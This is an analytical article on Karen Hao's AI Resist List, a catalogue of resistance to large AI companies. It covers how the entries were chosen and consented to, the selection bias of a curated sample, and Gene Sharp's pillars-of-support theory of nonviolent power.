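# The AI Resist List: Karen Hao's catalogue of resistance to the AI industry

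## The launch, the people behind it and the idea of an "AI empire"

The AI Resist List is an online catalogue of people and groups who oppose the large artificial intelligence companies or build alternatives to their products. The journalist Karen Hao launched it with three partner organisations and a team of researchers and other journalists on 20 May 2026, the first anniversary of her book *Empire of AI*, a history of OpenAI. The catalogue's central idea, taken from that book, is that the leading AI companies resemble colonial empires in how they take resources and how they justify taking them. Its makers want to show that the present course of AI is a choice, and that people outside the companies can still change it.

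The catalogue launched with roughly 30 examples of resistance and eight "Possible Futures", a section for projects that build alternatives, according to Hao's announcement, which the blogger spitevillage (2026) reproduced in *Karen Hao's AI Resist List*. The examples are grouped under nine headings that the makers call "pillars of support": narrative, funding, data, data centers, resource extraction, labor, adoption, surveillance and policy. A pillar is something the companies depend on and that people can weaken by withdrawing their cooperation. The makers borrowed the idea from an earlier list against authoritarianism by the American group Choose Democracy.

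Each entry names an action that a reader could copy, then briefly describes who took it and in which region. Under "Decenter US tech giants", the AI Resist List includes Digital Independence Day, a movement from Germany that holds workshops on the first Sunday of every month to help people leave the big American platforms. Other entries cover lawsuits, union campaigns, artworks and software. Petra Molnar, a lawyer and anthropologist whose research lab is one of the partners, writes that the entries range from the work of large organisations to that of a single person (Molnar (2026), in *The World Is Already Resisting AI*).

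The list's makers have described its scope inconsistently. Staff at Molnar's lab call it "a comprehensive database" on the home page of the Refugee Law Lab's *Algorithmic Justice for People on the Move*. The catalogue's introduction describes the entries as a sample that shows different approaches, not a comprehensive list. The introduction is more accurate, because thirty hand-picked cases can show what kinds of resistance exist but not how common each kind is or how often it works. Molnar acknowledges that the list "does not argue that resistance always succeeds".

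Ruth and Meyers (2026) write in *Tech Futures* that the catalogue is for committed campaigners, people who have given up on having any say over technology, and people who find talk of AI "eerie, cringe, or a little off". Sarah Ruth wrote copy for the project and Marion Meyers managed it. Most published accounts of the launch come from insiders like them, so these accounts are good evidence of what the makers intended but much weaker evidence of what the catalogue has achieved.

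### Hao and the partner organisations

Hao has a degree in mechanical engineering from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, according to the Whiting Foundation's *Karen Hao*. She worked as an application engineer at a startup that grew out of Google X, Google's laboratory for experimental projects, according to The Lawrentian's *Meet Karen* (2025). She then became senior AI editor at MIT Technology Review, covered American and Chinese technology companies for the Wall Street Journal, and now writes for The Atlantic and other publications. PEN America's *Karen Hao* credits her as the first journalist to profile OpenAI.

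The book draws on about 300 interviews with some 260 people, around 90 of them from OpenAI, according to the introduction to *Decolonizing the Future* (Hendrix, 2025), a conversation with Hao. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, would not speak to her. Hao told Hendrix that she had set out to write about the AI industry as a new form of empire, rather than about one company. She chose to focus on OpenAI because she needed a concrete story to carry readers through the argument.

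Three organisations built the catalogue with Hao. The Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) is a group of researchers, organisers and activists in North America, Europe and Africa who study the harms of current AI systems and develop alternatives. We and AI coordinates a free library of more accurate images of AI. It also wrote the project's framework, which sorts responses to AI into resisting, refusing, reclaiming and reimagining. The Refugee Law Lab at York University in Toronto studies border technology and the use of AI on refugees and other non-citizens. The team worked across seven time zones and, before publishing, contacted the groups it wanted to name.

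### Which AI the list opposes

"Artificial intelligence" is a loose term, and at the top of their home page the makers compare it with "transportation", which covers everything from bicycles to rockets. Someone can object to private jets and still take the bus. The makers oppose one branch of AI, the "large-scale, generative systems that power products like Claude, Gemini, and ChatGPT", and the companies that lead its development.

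Generative AI is software that produces text, images or computer code on request. A chatbot is built around a large language model, a program containing billions of adjustable numbers. Developers train the model by giving it enormous quantities of text, much of it from the internet, and having it guess the next fragment of each passage. After each round of guesses, an automatic procedure adjusts the numbers slightly to make the right continuation more likely. After a very large number of adjustments, the model can write fluently on most subjects. Training also needs data workers, who label, sort or moderate material, for example by marking abusive passages so that the finished product can avoid producing similar text.

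The computing happens in data centers, buildings full of specialised machines that run day and night. They use electricity to run and cool the machines, and many also use water for cooling. Hao told Jessica Washington of The Intercept that this water has to be fresh, and is often drinking water, because other kinds corrode the equipment or let bacteria grow (Washington, 2026). The largest sites, called hyperscale data centers, can each draw hundreds of megawatts. Luccioni and LaCroix (2026), in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?*, cite industry estimates that the biggest cloud companies and specialised AI operators had about 22 per cent of the world's data center capacity in 2018 and 48 per cent in 2025, and are forecast to have over two-thirds in 2031.

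The growth is based on what researchers call the scaling hypothesis, the view that a model's abilities improve as its size increases, which requires more data and computing power. Altman has described an ambition to build 250 gigawatts of data centers by 2033 at a cost of $10 trillion. That is about 45 times New York City's average power use of 5.5 gigawatts. Hao told Washington that so much infrastructure "is actually not technically necessary". This is the most contestable part of her case, since large models have become far more capable since 2022. Her position is easier to defend if it means that other kinds of AI could provide many of the benefits people want while using far fewer resources.

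The catalogue leaves much of AI uncriticised and even celebrates some of it. Among the alternatives it features is a speech-recognition tool for te reo Māori (the Māori language), which the New Zealand broadcaster Te Hiku Media built with the community's consent and for the community's purposes. Hao also discusses this work in her book, and *Does the AI industry operate like a modern colonial empire?*, a review in Science News, concludes from this example that she does not see AI itself as the problem. Speaking to Giussani in *Toppling the AI Empire*, Hao compared AI to clothing. When people learned how badly some manufacturers treated their workers, they did not give up clothes. Workers organised, governments regulated, and customers gained some choice over which practices to support.

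The entries do not always fit the definition on the home page. O Panóptico, a Brazilian project in the catalogue, monitors the use of facial recognition in public security. Facial recognition identifies people and does not generate content, so it falls outside the definition, although surveillance is one of the nine pillars. Writing about protest in general, Luccioni and LaCroix argue that "AI" does not refer to any single class of technology, and that campaigns that treat it as one powerful thing can end up confirming the companies' own account of what they sell. The makers avoid much of this problem by naming products and companies, but less so when an entry concerns some other technology that is linked to the rest only because people call it AI.

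### Why Hao calls the companies empires

The comparison began with reporting Hao did from 2019 onwards. She kept finding companies from rich countries that went to poorer ones for cheap labor or for data that privacy law protected less well. In South Africa she looked at facial recognition companies, which were collecting more images of Black faces there while the industry faced criticism because its products made more mistakes on dark-skinned people. These cases became a series on AI and colonialism for MIT Technology Review. The series covered the AI industry as a whole, but in the book she treats each company as an empire of its own. This lets her include rivalry, because European empires regularly pointed to one another to justify their expansion.

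Her argument starts with the claim that AI companies take resources that do not belong to them, as empires did to grow rich. The companies train their models on the work of writers and artists without paying them, and on personal material such as photographs that people put in online albums with no idea they would be used this way. They also need energy and water to run their data centers, and land to build them on, which Hao stresses in Bianet's *Behind the scenes of the Empire of AI*.

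Hao extends the parallel to labor. Workers in Kenya and Venezuela have sorted and labelled the material that AI products depend on, some of them for a few dollars a day. Hao told Hendrix about Kenyans who read descriptions of violence and sexual abuse so that OpenAI could build a filter for its models. They earned about $2 an hour, while the company's researchers received pay packages in the millions. Hao sees no technical reason for a gap that size and attributes it to a belief about whose work counts. Her comparison also includes workers who lose bargaining power when employers adopt AI products.

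Hao then argues that the companies control knowledge. Most AI researchers now work for them or depend on their money, so the companies' priorities decide much of what anyone studies. She also says that the companies actively censor inconvenient findings. In a review of the book, the Hungarian scholar Tibor Dessewffy gives a milder reading, in which they exert control through unequal access and visibility and don't need formal censorship (Dessewffy, in *Too early to tell*). His reading is easier to support and is enough for the comparison with empires.

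The last part is the mission, which colonial powers described as bringing progress to the people they ruled. OpenAI says it will build artificial general intelligence, or AGI, and make sure that it benefits all of humanity. The company defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", but in Hao's account the meaning changes with the audience, from a wonderful assistant for customers to a financial threshold in an agreement with Microsoft and a cure for cancer before Congress. People can use a goal this large and vague to excuse a lot of harm in the present. The mission also depends on having an enemy. OpenAI first gave that role to Google, and Silicon Valley now mostly gives it to China, warning that disaster will follow if the wrong side builds AGI first.

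Hao acknowledges differences between AI companies and the empires she compares them to. The companies "are not engaged in the same overt violence and brutality", she said in a talk reported in the University of Virginia's *Where the 'Empire of AI' is Leading Us*. She had made the same reservation in her earlier series for MIT Technology Review, writing in *Artificial intelligence is creating a new colonial world order* that equating the two would diminish the traumas of the past. They also differ in speed, because the British Empire moved at the pace of ships, while an AI company can make dozens of decisions in an hour that affect billions of people.

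The book's account of OpenAI connects all this to the list of resistance. People at OpenAI decided to build ever larger models and turn them into a chatbot, driven by particular beliefs, rivalries and commercial pressures. Hao argues that because a few people chose this course, it was never inevitable, and other people can push for a different one.

### Is it really an empire?

The most serious objection to the word "empire" is that it adds drama but explains little. Dessewffy points out that the book's only explicit historical parallel is the British East India Company, and that the comparison is sketchy. This leaves open whether Hao has found a new kind of empire or renamed familiar digital capitalism. He also doubts that AI companies created the conditions she describes. Venezuelans took up data labelling because their economy had collapsed, and for some of them the work was both exploitation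 and a means of survival.

The historian Quinn Slobodian goes further in The Ideas Letter's *Digital Bandung*. An empire, classically defined, is a large expanding state that rules diverse peoples through hierarchy and unequal status. Private adventurers often came first, but imperialism was mostly a state project in the end. Poor countries had to deal with powerful foreign corporations long before AI, and people could see the problem without calling it "empire". Slobodian adds that the split between colonizer and colonized fits the AI industry badly, because users get real pleasure and convenience from its products and more than half of Americans have a financial stake in the big technology companies, many through a pension or retirement fund.

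Hao answers the first part with the example of the East India Company. She told Hendrix that it began as a trading business and turned economic leverage in India into political leverage until it could act as it pleased. The British state backed it throughout and eventually took over its territory. She sees a similar alliance forming between Silicon Valley and Washington, each hoping to use the other. She partly concedes the second part, telling Giussani that many people clearly get something out of AI tools and that she does not expect everyone to abstain as she does.

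The East India Company shows that a company can be an imperial power. It doesn't show that OpenAI is one, because the East India Company kept an army and collected taxes, and no AI company does either. The comparison is strongest on resources, labor and self-justification, and weakest on political rule. Hao could also answer that the word "empire" is useful because it lets a novelist with a copyright claim, a Kenyan moderator and a town short of water see that they are up against the same companies. Slobodian concedes something similar, that talk of empire can mobilize people even where it explains little. That may be reason enough for a catalogue of resistance to keep the word, and none of the entries depends on the historical comparison being right.

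### The *Democracy Now!* interview

On 22 May 2026, two days after the launch, the American news programme Democracy Now! aired *AI Resist List*, a segment in which Amy Goodman and Juan González interviewed Hao from London. The occasion was President Trump's abrupt decision the day before to call off a ceremony at which he was expected to sign an executive order on AI. He reportedly did so after Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the investor David Sacks warned him about the regulations. Hao called it "a perfect illustration" of technology billionaires who have "fused with the state" and override what the public wants. She cited polling in which 80 per cent of Americans were concerned about AI.

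González then asked about the crowds at city council and county meetings opposing data centers. Hao said that these protests had "successfully stalled over $100 billion worth of these facilities" in 2025, but gave no source for the figure. She attributed the anger to the cost of living. Many Americans struggle to pay for food, and a data center gives them something visible to blame because, in her account, it uses local power and water, raises utility bills, and makes billionaires richer.

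The last 30 seconds were about the catalogue itself. Hao said it was "meant to center hope" and "meant to center action", by showing the different ways anyone can put pressure on the AI industry and help shape the technology.

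## How the entries were found, checked and chosen

The catalogue grew partly out of *Resisting, Refusing, Reclaiming, Reimagining*, a paper that We and AI published in October 2025. The paper describes people who defy the claim that AI will develop along its present path whatever the public wants, and sorts their actions into the four groups named in its title. In We and AI's *To increase public power in AI decision making*, Aphie Gover, Bruna Martins, Laura Hernández and Sarah Ruth begin their account of the launch with this paper. They recall an "immediate and overwhelming" response to it, with mentions even in corporate channels where they had never expected to appear.

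Some of the later entries were probably familiar to We and AI by then. The paper cites the wiki of the permacomputing movement, which wants to change what computing takes from people and the planet, and a magazine article about Māori efforts to protect their language from big technology companies. The finished catalogue includes both permacomputing and Te Hiku Media's speech-recognition tool.

### Scoping and consent

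Two journalists first surveyed what the catalogue might include. Wael Qarssifi, who comes from Syria, has reported on how surveillance affects people there, in Malaysia and in the European Union. Verónica Martínez, a reporter and photojournalist in Ciudad Juárez and El Paso, covers surveillance and militarization along the border between Mexico and the United States. Both were fellows of the Migration and Technology Monitor, an archive and fellowship programme that the Refugee Law Lab set up with several other organisations.

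The makers wanted people with experience of migration and borders to lead this stage. Molnar argues that researchers who document the harms of technology often repeat the problem they criticise by taking knowledge from a community, processing it elsewhere and returning it in a form that the community neither recognises nor controls. Qarssifi and Martínez also brought Arabic and Spanish, and contacts in their regions.

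Contacts like these help a team find campaigns that the English-language press has missed, but they also influence which campaigns the team finds. The nine countries that Molnar names as sources of examples include two Spanish-speaking ones, Chile and Uruguay, but no Arabic-speaking ones. The catalogue also has entries from Brazil and Hong Kong, which she doesn't name, so her list is only weak evidence of how unevenly a small team covers the world.

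The team contacted every initiative before publication, included no group without its consent, and reviewed each description several times for accuracy and safety. The safety review makes sense because a careless description could lead to someone losing their job. The catalogue includes more than 1,000 Amazon employees who signed an open letter criticising their own company's AI plans, and data workers in Nairobi who have organised to demand better contracts from the firms that hire them.

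Molnar reports one exception to the consent rule, for a person the team could not reach but whose details a lawsuit had already documented extensively. Keeping the entry was reasonable on privacy grounds, because the catalogue would reveal little that isn't already in the court papers. The lawsuit does less to justify going without consent, because someone can accept being named in a lawsuit and still not want to be held up as an example for strangers to copy.

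Asking for consent also changes what a catalogue can contain. A group that has disbanded may have nobody left to answer an email, and workers who quietly sabotage a system at their office have good reason to refuse. Successful, stable and public campaigns can agree much more easily.

The rule may also affect the tone of the entries, because a group that can refuse to appear has some power over how the team describes it. *Introducing the Resist List* (Ruth and Meyers, 2026) calls the catalogue a "curated journalistic resource", but reporters don't normally need a campaign's permission to describe what it did in public, so they are free to report that it failed. Molnar does not specify who reviewed the drafts or how many groups declined.

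### Where the entries come from

Nearly six in ten of the entries tied to a specific region come from what the makers call the Global Majority, the peoples of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Middle East. Molnar says the list emphasises these regions, rather than Silicon Valley or Brussels, because companies and governments often deploy AI there with fewer legal safeguards and more potential for harm, and because some of the most inventive resistance is already happening there.

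The phrase "tied to a specific region" affects the percentage because the AI Resist List labels some entries with a region, such as Europe, and others as "Global", and the global ones are left out of the calculation. Suppose, as an invented example, that 8 of 30 entries are global and 13 of the remaining 22 come from the Global Majority. Those 13 entries make up 59 per cent of the entries tied to a region, which fits Molnar's description, but 43 per cent of the whole catalogue.

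The labels also involve judgement. Better Images of AI, an image library that the British organisation We and AI coordinates, is labelled global. Labelling projects by where their organisers work would make it a European entry and slightly lower the Global Majority's share. Japan falls under the makers' term because it is in Asia, but it is also one of the world's richest countries, and the argument about weak safeguards fits it less well than it fits Kenya or the Democratic Republic of Congo. The calculation includes only about 20 entries, so moving one changes the result by around five percentage points.

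Six in ten is still too low a share by population, since these regions hold more than four-fifths of the world's people. But it is almost certainly far more than they get in the usual English-language coverage of AI, which dwells on a handful of American companies and their critics. The makers were trying to correct that coverage, and by this measure they did.

### A curated list that takes suggestions

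Some descriptions of the catalogue could give the impression that it is crowdsourced, with anyone able to add an entry. Molnar calls it "a participatory map, built from the ground up", and Ruth and Meyers invite anyone working on a suitable initiative to contribute to "the growing repository". *Pause before you leap* (2026), in the Indian Institute of Technology Madras magazine Shaastra, describes it as a public platform of communities.

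The makers looked for cases themselves and picked the ones they wanted, which is why the introduction to the AI Resist List uses the word "sample". Outsiders can send suggestions through a contact form, but they can't publish entries themselves. The catalogue is participatory in that the groups helped decide whether they would appear.

The makers seem to have expected the catalogue to grow, since Hao put "thus far" before the count of roughly 30 in the announcement that spitevillage reproduced. That is still the latest published count. Shaastra interviewed Marion Meyers, the project manager, for its August 2026 issue, but the article gave no new total and mentioned no additions or removals. No published report of a change has turned up since May. This is weak evidence that the catalogue has stayed the same, because journalists rarely report small additions to a website. We and AI also planned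 a companion site, notinevitable.ai, for essays, research and stories about resistance, so some new material may appear there instead.

### What readers can learn from a chosen sample

Meyers told Shaastra that the project was a response to the story that "the AI train is unstoppable and there is nothing anyone can do". A few well-documented cases are enough to answer the second claim. If a Japanese union petitioned a labor commission over the data IBM uses to help set wages, and the case ended with agreements in the union's favor, then the union was able to do something. How the team found the union doesn't affect this argument, as long as the account is true.

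The cases also show that resistance takes many forms besides protests outside data centers. They include lawsuits, a hunger strike, a browser plugin that makes chatbots very slow, and a day when residents of a Chilean town answered strangers' questions in place of a chatbot.

The catalogue cannot show how often resistance succeeds because of selection bias, meaning that the cases that reach a collection differ systematically from those that don't. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 campaigns against AI companies, 50 win something, so the true success rate is 5 per cent. An editor wants 30 entries. Winning campaigns attract more press, last longer and answer more emails, so in this example each is ten times as likely as a losing one to end up in the collection.

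| | All campaigns | Chance of selection | Expected entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Won something | 50 | 20.7% | about 10 |
| Won nothing | 950 | 2.07% | about 20 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 30 |

About a third of the entries are now successes, almost seven times the true rate, even though the editor has reported nothing false. A reader would see the same ten successes if a third of all campaigns won and the editor picked entries at random. The reader can't distinguish these two cases from the 30 entries alone. That would take a list of all the campaigns, including the failures, or at least a random sample from such a list.

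The catalogue could also make resistance look less successful than it is, if the team preferred brave or unusual actions to effective ones. The makers did not set out to collect victories, and several entries describe efforts with no result yet, such as a pilot programme of mental health care for Kenyan data workers. It is hard to tell the direction or size of the bias from the entries.

Choosing entries for variety hides how common each kind of action is. If an editor spread 30 entries evenly across nine pillars, each pillar would get about three. The list would then include three campaigns against data centers and three about mining, even if the data center campaigns were a hundred times as common. Shaastra reports that the loudest opposition so far has been to data centers, and that Meyers considers them only part of the problem. An editor who agrees with her has a good reason to give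 data centers less space than the number of campaigns against them would justify.

This limits some of the conclusions people have drawn from the project. Molnar writes that labor is the most consistent theme in the catalogue. That fairly describes the entries she and her colleagues included, but it doesn't show that labor is the main concern of people who resist AI. She also derives four demands from the entries: transparency, participation in decisions, attention to the whole supply chain, and public control over who builds AI infrastructure and on what terms. The entries she cites support these demands, but a different set of 30, with more parents worried about chatbots or more engineers worried about losing control of very capable systems, could have produced different demands.

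The same limit prevents the catalogue from settling whether there is a movement at all. Hao's announcement describes resistance as "blossoming everywhere". Hauptfleisch (2026), in *Resistance Against AI Is Not Futile. A List Is A Good Start*, thinks that resistance has to become a movement and has not yet done so, because critics lack a common language for what is wrong and what to do about it. Thirty scattered cases are compatible with both views. Hauptfleisch's case for the catalogue is more modest and easier to defend, because it does not require a complete list. He thinks the suggested actions are not new, but that it helps to have them in one place, and that people who want to build a movement need to see what others are already doing. He compares this to the early days of internet activism, when mapping the available resources always came first.

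### Makers who also appear in the list or write about it

Better Images of AI is both an entry in the catalogue and a project of one of the catalogue's makers. We and AI states this connection on its home page, and Molnar mentions it when she describes the library. The catalogue's short description at launch left it out, calling the project "a global community image library" and referring to the people who run it as "they". Adding the coordinating organisation's name would have fixed this in a few words.

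The overlap does little damage, because the image library is only one of about 30 entries and fits the catalogue's stated purpose. The makers also say on the home page that they have themselves "built, documented, and imagined radical alternatives", so readers can tell they aren't neutral. Including a partner's project would be a bigger problem if the catalogue ranked its entries or gave out money.

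The early accounts of the project matter more because they supply most of what outsiders know about how the team worked. Ruth and Meyers open their article by stating their jobs on the catalogue. Their author notes don't mention We and AI, although Meyers has freelanced for it and Ruth co-wrote its launch post. The article also recommends We and AI's framework and companion site. The omission is small because the article names We and AI as a partner, but a reader who knew of these ties would take the recommendation a little less seriously.

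Molnar is the main source for the consent procedure. She writes of "our Refugee Law Lab" and calls Qarssifi and Martínez colleagues, so her readers know that she is describing her own side's work. The Refugee Law Lab adds that she is its associate director and administers the Migration and Technology Monitor, the programme the scoping fellows came from. She is in a good position to know what happened, and these ties don't make her account less likely to be true, but she has a stake in the claim that every group was contacted and agreed. Hauptfleisch, who writes as an outsider, takes his account of the project's aims from Hao and the home page. A journalist could easily test the procedure by asking a few of the groups whether they had agreed to appear and had seen the text first.

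## The theory of power behind the nine "pillars of support"

The introduction to the AI Resist List attributes the present course of AI partly to "the active participation and tacit consent of people globally". This use of "consent" comes from a tradition of thinking about dictatorships, which holds that a ruler's power comes from the people who carry out orders, pay taxes and go to work, and that it shrinks when enough of them stop. With the nine pillars, the list's makers try to apply this idea to companies.

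### From Gene Sharp to Choose Democracy

The American political scientist Gene Sharp gave the theory its modern form. In *The Politics of Nonviolent Action, Part 1* (1973), he rejected the common view that power comes from violence and that only greater violence can control it. He later condensed the argument into a short paper, *The Role of Power in Nonviolent Struggle* (1990), which says that the power of rulers "is not intrinsic to them" and has to come from the society they govern.

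Sharp listed six sources of this power. Authority is people's belief that the rulers have a right to command. Human resources are the people who obey and help the rulers, and skills and knowledge are what those people know and can do. Intangible factors include habits of obedience and a shared ideology. Material resources include money, property, transport and communications. Sanctions are the punishments rulers can impose.

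Sharp argued that sanctions also depend on cooperation, even when a ruler has an army. Police and soldiers have to obey, and a punishment works only if people fear it enough to start cooperating again. He did not think this made dictators easy to remove, because people have to refuse in large numbers and keep refusing while the regime punishes them. That usually takes unions, churches, towns or other bodies that can act independently of the ruler, since a regime can deal with isolated individuals "one by one".

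The refusal also has to be active. *Gene Sharp's Theory of Power*, a review essay by the social scientist Brian Martin, says that in Sharp's theory, grumbling, alienation or critical analysis alone poses little threat to a ruler. The essay also lists some of the reasons Sharp gives for people's obedience, including indifference and a lack of self-confidence. The catalogue's makers are plainly worried about that lack of confidence when they attack the idea that nobody can change the course of AI.

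*The Politics of Gene Sharp* (Martin, 2013) describes how academics mostly ignored Sharp while activists took up his work enthusiastically. One reason is that Sharp defended nonviolence on practical grounds. Gandhi had treated it as a moral commitment, but Sharp thought people could use it simply because it improved their chances of winning.

Robert Helvey, a US Army officer for nearly thirty years, met Sharp at Harvard in 1987–88 and turned the theory into something closer to a planning manual. *On Strategic Nonviolent Conflict* (Helvey, 2004) pointed out that the six sources of power reach a government through organisations. A police force, for example, provides manpower, skills and the means of punishment. Helvey called such organisations pillars of support, and compared a government that loses them to a building whose supports give way. He thought opponents of a regime should start by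 working out which organisations it depends on most.

He also considered how easily campaigners could reach the people inside each pillar. Police officers usually live in the communities they police and have relatives and friends there, while soldiers often have separate housing, shops and schools. Helvey repeats one of Sharp's stories from Norway under German occupation, in which local police told a family exactly when they would come to arrest one of its members. The officers followed their orders, but their warning made the orders useless. A pillar can therefore weaken long before anyone in it openly changes sides.

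Later trainers added that campaigners should pull a pillar towards their side, because people who feel attacked may defend the regime more firmly. Commons Library's *Pillars of Support*, an online guide for campaigners, gives the example of Serbia, where opponents of Slobodan Milošević gave soldiers presents and had friendly conversations with them. When protesters moved to occupy his residence, neither the police nor the army intervened.

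The catalogue's makers borrowed the pillars from Choose Democracy, which applies these ideas to the second Trump administration. It advises people who want to fight authoritarianism to get together with others, "pressure a pillar of support to defect", and commit to a long-term project. According to Waging Nonviolence's *Resistance to Trump is everywhere* (2025), Choose Democracy's Resist List was newly launched as of March 2025 and used social media to collect stories of protest that the mainstream news often missed. Hao's team also borrowed the list's name, but published a fixed selection of cases, whereas Choose Democracy kept adding new ones.

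### From institutions to resources

Helvey's pillars supported governments and were groups of people, such as the police and the army, who could stop obeying. The catalogue's nine pillars support AI companies and are mostly resources, activities or beliefs. Things like data and data centers can't withdraw their support themselves, so to use the theory, a campaigner first has to work out who provides each pillar and what those people could refuse to do.

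| Pillar | Who supplies it | What they could refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Narrative | Journalists, researchers, the public | To repeat exaggerated claims |
| Funding | Investors and lenders | To provide new money |
| Data | Writers, artists, people who post online | To let companies collect their material |
| Data centers | Landowners, local councils, utilities | To provide land, permits or power |
| Resource extraction | Miners and mining communities | To work or to give access to land |
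| Labor | Engineers, data workers, other employees | To work, or to work on certain projects |
| Adoption | Employers, schools, individual users | To buy or use the products |
| Surveillance | Police and border agencies | To buy or renew systems |
| Policy | Legislators, regulators, courts | To grant subsidies or favourable rules |

Surveillance fits the scheme least well. It is a use of AI, and it supports the companies only because government agencies pay for it. People under surveillance supply information about themselves but usually have no practical way to withhold it. Their best route is to pressure the agency that buys the system or the legislators who fund it, which means working through the policy pillar.

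The suppliers also differ in how much they can do alone. A council can stop a project at a site by rejecting the planning application, while one person who closes a chatbot account removes only a tiny fraction of a company's revenue. Sharp's point about organisation therefore matters most for data and adoption, where the companies draw on millions of unconnected people.

### How a refusal reaches a company's decision

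Campaigners who follow this theory identify something their opponent needs, find out who supplies it, and persuade those people to withhold it. If this makes holding out worse for the opponent than giving way, the opponent has a reason to change course. Just Security's *Big Tents and Collective Action Can Defeat Authoritarianism* describes the same process against autocrats, in which workers withhold labor, businesses withhold money, religious organisations withhold moral approval, and officials work slowly or badly.

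Sharp described four ways such a conflict can end. In conversion, the opponents come to agree with the campaigners, which he thought happened only occasionally. In accommodation, they keep their opinions but make concessions because they judge this to be their best option. In nonviolent coercion, they remain in place but can no longer enforce their will. In disintegration, they no longer exist as an organised group. Sharp considered accommodation the most common outcome, and it is also the most realistic aim for a campaign against a large company.

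The dispute between the Japanese union JMITU and IBM over AI-assisted pay shows most of this chain. A company that sets pay this way needs employees to accept the results, or at least keep working under them. The workforce supplied that cooperation, and the union gave its members a way to act together.

The union petitioned a Tokyo labor commission to make IBM disclose the data behind its AI-assisted pay decisions, arguing that "humans place too much faith in decisions taken by AI". Once the commission accepted the petition, IBM faced an official proceeding and a possible order to disclose the data. The company settled, and Molnar reports that the agreements favoured the union. In Sharp's terms this looks like accommodation, since nothing in Molnar's account suggests that IBM changed its mind about using AI to set pay.

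The case fits the theory imperfectly. JMITU's members refused to accept the decisions but did not stop working, and much of their leverage came from a public body with legal powers. The union was also asking for information, which usually costs an employer less than raising wages or removing a system. Only the order of events suggests that IBM settled because of the cost. Staff at Kaiser Permanente, an American healthcare provider also in the catalogue, came closer to Sharp's model when they stopped work for six and a half months, but they were seeking a new contract and AI was only one of their concerns.

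Many of the other entries rely on courts, regulators or publicity too. Stephan and Chenoweth, whose research is the best-known test of the theory, exclude lobbying, electioneering and legislating from their definition of nonviolent struggle because these work through normal political channels. The catalogue uses a broader idea of resistance, which makes sense where courts and regulators are open to the public. Evidence about strikes and mass disobedience therefore covers only some of the actions it recommends.

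### The four Rs

Campaigners can use the pillars to decide where to apply pressure, while We and AI's four Rs describe the kind of response someone is making. Ismael Kherroubi Garcia, who co-wrote the paper that introduced the four Rs, defines one of them, resisting, in *Crafting Participatory Tech Futures* (2026) as organising against a wide range of AI technologies and practices because of the injustices they perpetuate. The New Mexico residents' lawsuit over Project Jupiter, a planned data center, is an example.

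Refusing can come from the same concerns but is more individual, local or targeted. Kherroubi Garcia gives the example of declining to use large language models in education. The catalogue includes a similar case at South Island School in Hong Kong, where students and teachers are replacing the big technology companies' platforms.

Reclaiming means building or using AI around the needs of a grassroots or minoritised community, as Te Hiku Media did with its Māori speech-recognition tool. Reimagining means drawing on historical and marginalised forms of knowledge to design more inclusive technologies that respect different social and natural environments. The permacomputing movement fits reimagining best, although Ruth and Meyers mention it together with Te Hiku Media's tool and don't assign either example to a single R.

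A campaigner can combine the two schemes by asking what each R would look like for a given pillar. For data, resisting could mean suing a company that took people's work without permission, and refusing could mean keeping photographs off a platform that uses them for training. A community that collects recordings of its own language and controls who uses them is reclaiming data. Designers who plan computing that needs very little data are reimagining it.

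The catalogue does not present this grid. Molnar writes that the four Rs organise the list, but the launch copy of its home page groups the entries by pillar and labels each with a type of action, such as "Support, build, and use alternatives to Big Tech tools". The Rs are most visible in the separate section on Possible Futures, which Ruth and Meyers describe as a place for reimagining and reclaiming. Nine pillars and four Rs make 36 combinations, so a catalogue with fewer than 40 cases could cover most of them only once.

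People who use the Rs don't always mean the same thing by them. Helena Prins, who advises universities and colleges in British Columbia on teaching, applies them to the classroom. In *Against Inevitability*, she uses "reclaiming" to mean turning attention from tools back to relationships and human expertise, while Kherroubi Garcia's definition is about building and using AI. Prins also suggests that people may have to give up the idea that resistance must be collective.

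That last suggestion conflicts with Sharp's theory. Banning chatbots from an essay assignment may be excellent for a lecturer's students, but it puts almost no pressure on the company that makes the chatbot. Thousands of lecturers who persuaded their universities to cancel a contract would put pressure on it. The pillars are better than the four Rs for judging whether a response could change what a company does, though the four Rs are useful for describing all the ways people respond to AI.

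Reclaiming and reimagining have a place in Sharp's theory. He counted alternative economic institutions and new social patterns among the methods of nonviolent intervention, alongside sit-ins and fasts. An alternative makes refusal easier because people give up less when they leave. For example, a school can drop a company's software more easily if it has a working replacement. A good alternative can therefore weaken the adoption pillar even if its builders never protest.

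### The evidence from campaigns against governments

The best-known test of these ideas is *Why Civil Resistance Works* (Stephan and Chenoweth, 2008), which covers 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006. It found that major nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53 per cent of the time and violent ones 26 per cent. Nearly all the campaigns aimed to remove a regime, end a foreign occupation or win independence for a territory. A campaign counted as a success if it achieved its stated objective within two years of its end and had a discernible effect on the outcome. The researchers put partial gains, such as limited autonomy, in a separate category.

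Some of the results fit the theory of pillars well. Stephan and Chenoweth estimated that, among campaigns that faced a violent crackdown, nonviolent ones were more than six times as likely as violent ones to succeed fully. Large-scale defections by the security forces more than quadrupled a campaign's chances. The researchers argued that violence against unarmed people tends to backfire because it angers the public and makes supporters of the regime doubt the regime.

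The theory fits less well with another of Stephan and Chenoweth's results, that nonviolent methods had no statistically significant effect on whether security forces defected. Security forces did defect in 52 per cent of the successful nonviolent campaigns and 32 per cent of the successful violent ones, and civil servants or business leaders may have changed sides without being counted. The study gives good evidence that campaigns do better when a pillar withdraws its support, but much weaker evidence that nonviolence causes the withdrawal.

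The researchers acknowledged that their data may exaggerate success, because campaigns that a government crushed early often left no record. They asked experts to look for missing failures, but could not be sure of finding them all. Of every 100 nonviolent campaigns in the data, 53 succeeded. If another 100 had failed unnoticed, the true success rate would be 26.5 per cent, about the same as the recorded rate for violent campaigns. So the nonviolent advantage would remain if a moderate number of failures were missing, but not if a very large number were. Violent campaigns must have missing failures too, which would lower their success rate as well.

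People may also choose nonviolence where they already have a better chance of winning. Chenoweth (2020), in *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance*, replies that the advantage remains after accounting for the regime's type, military capacity and use of repression. This weakens the objection, although researchers can't measure everything that affects a campaign's prospects.

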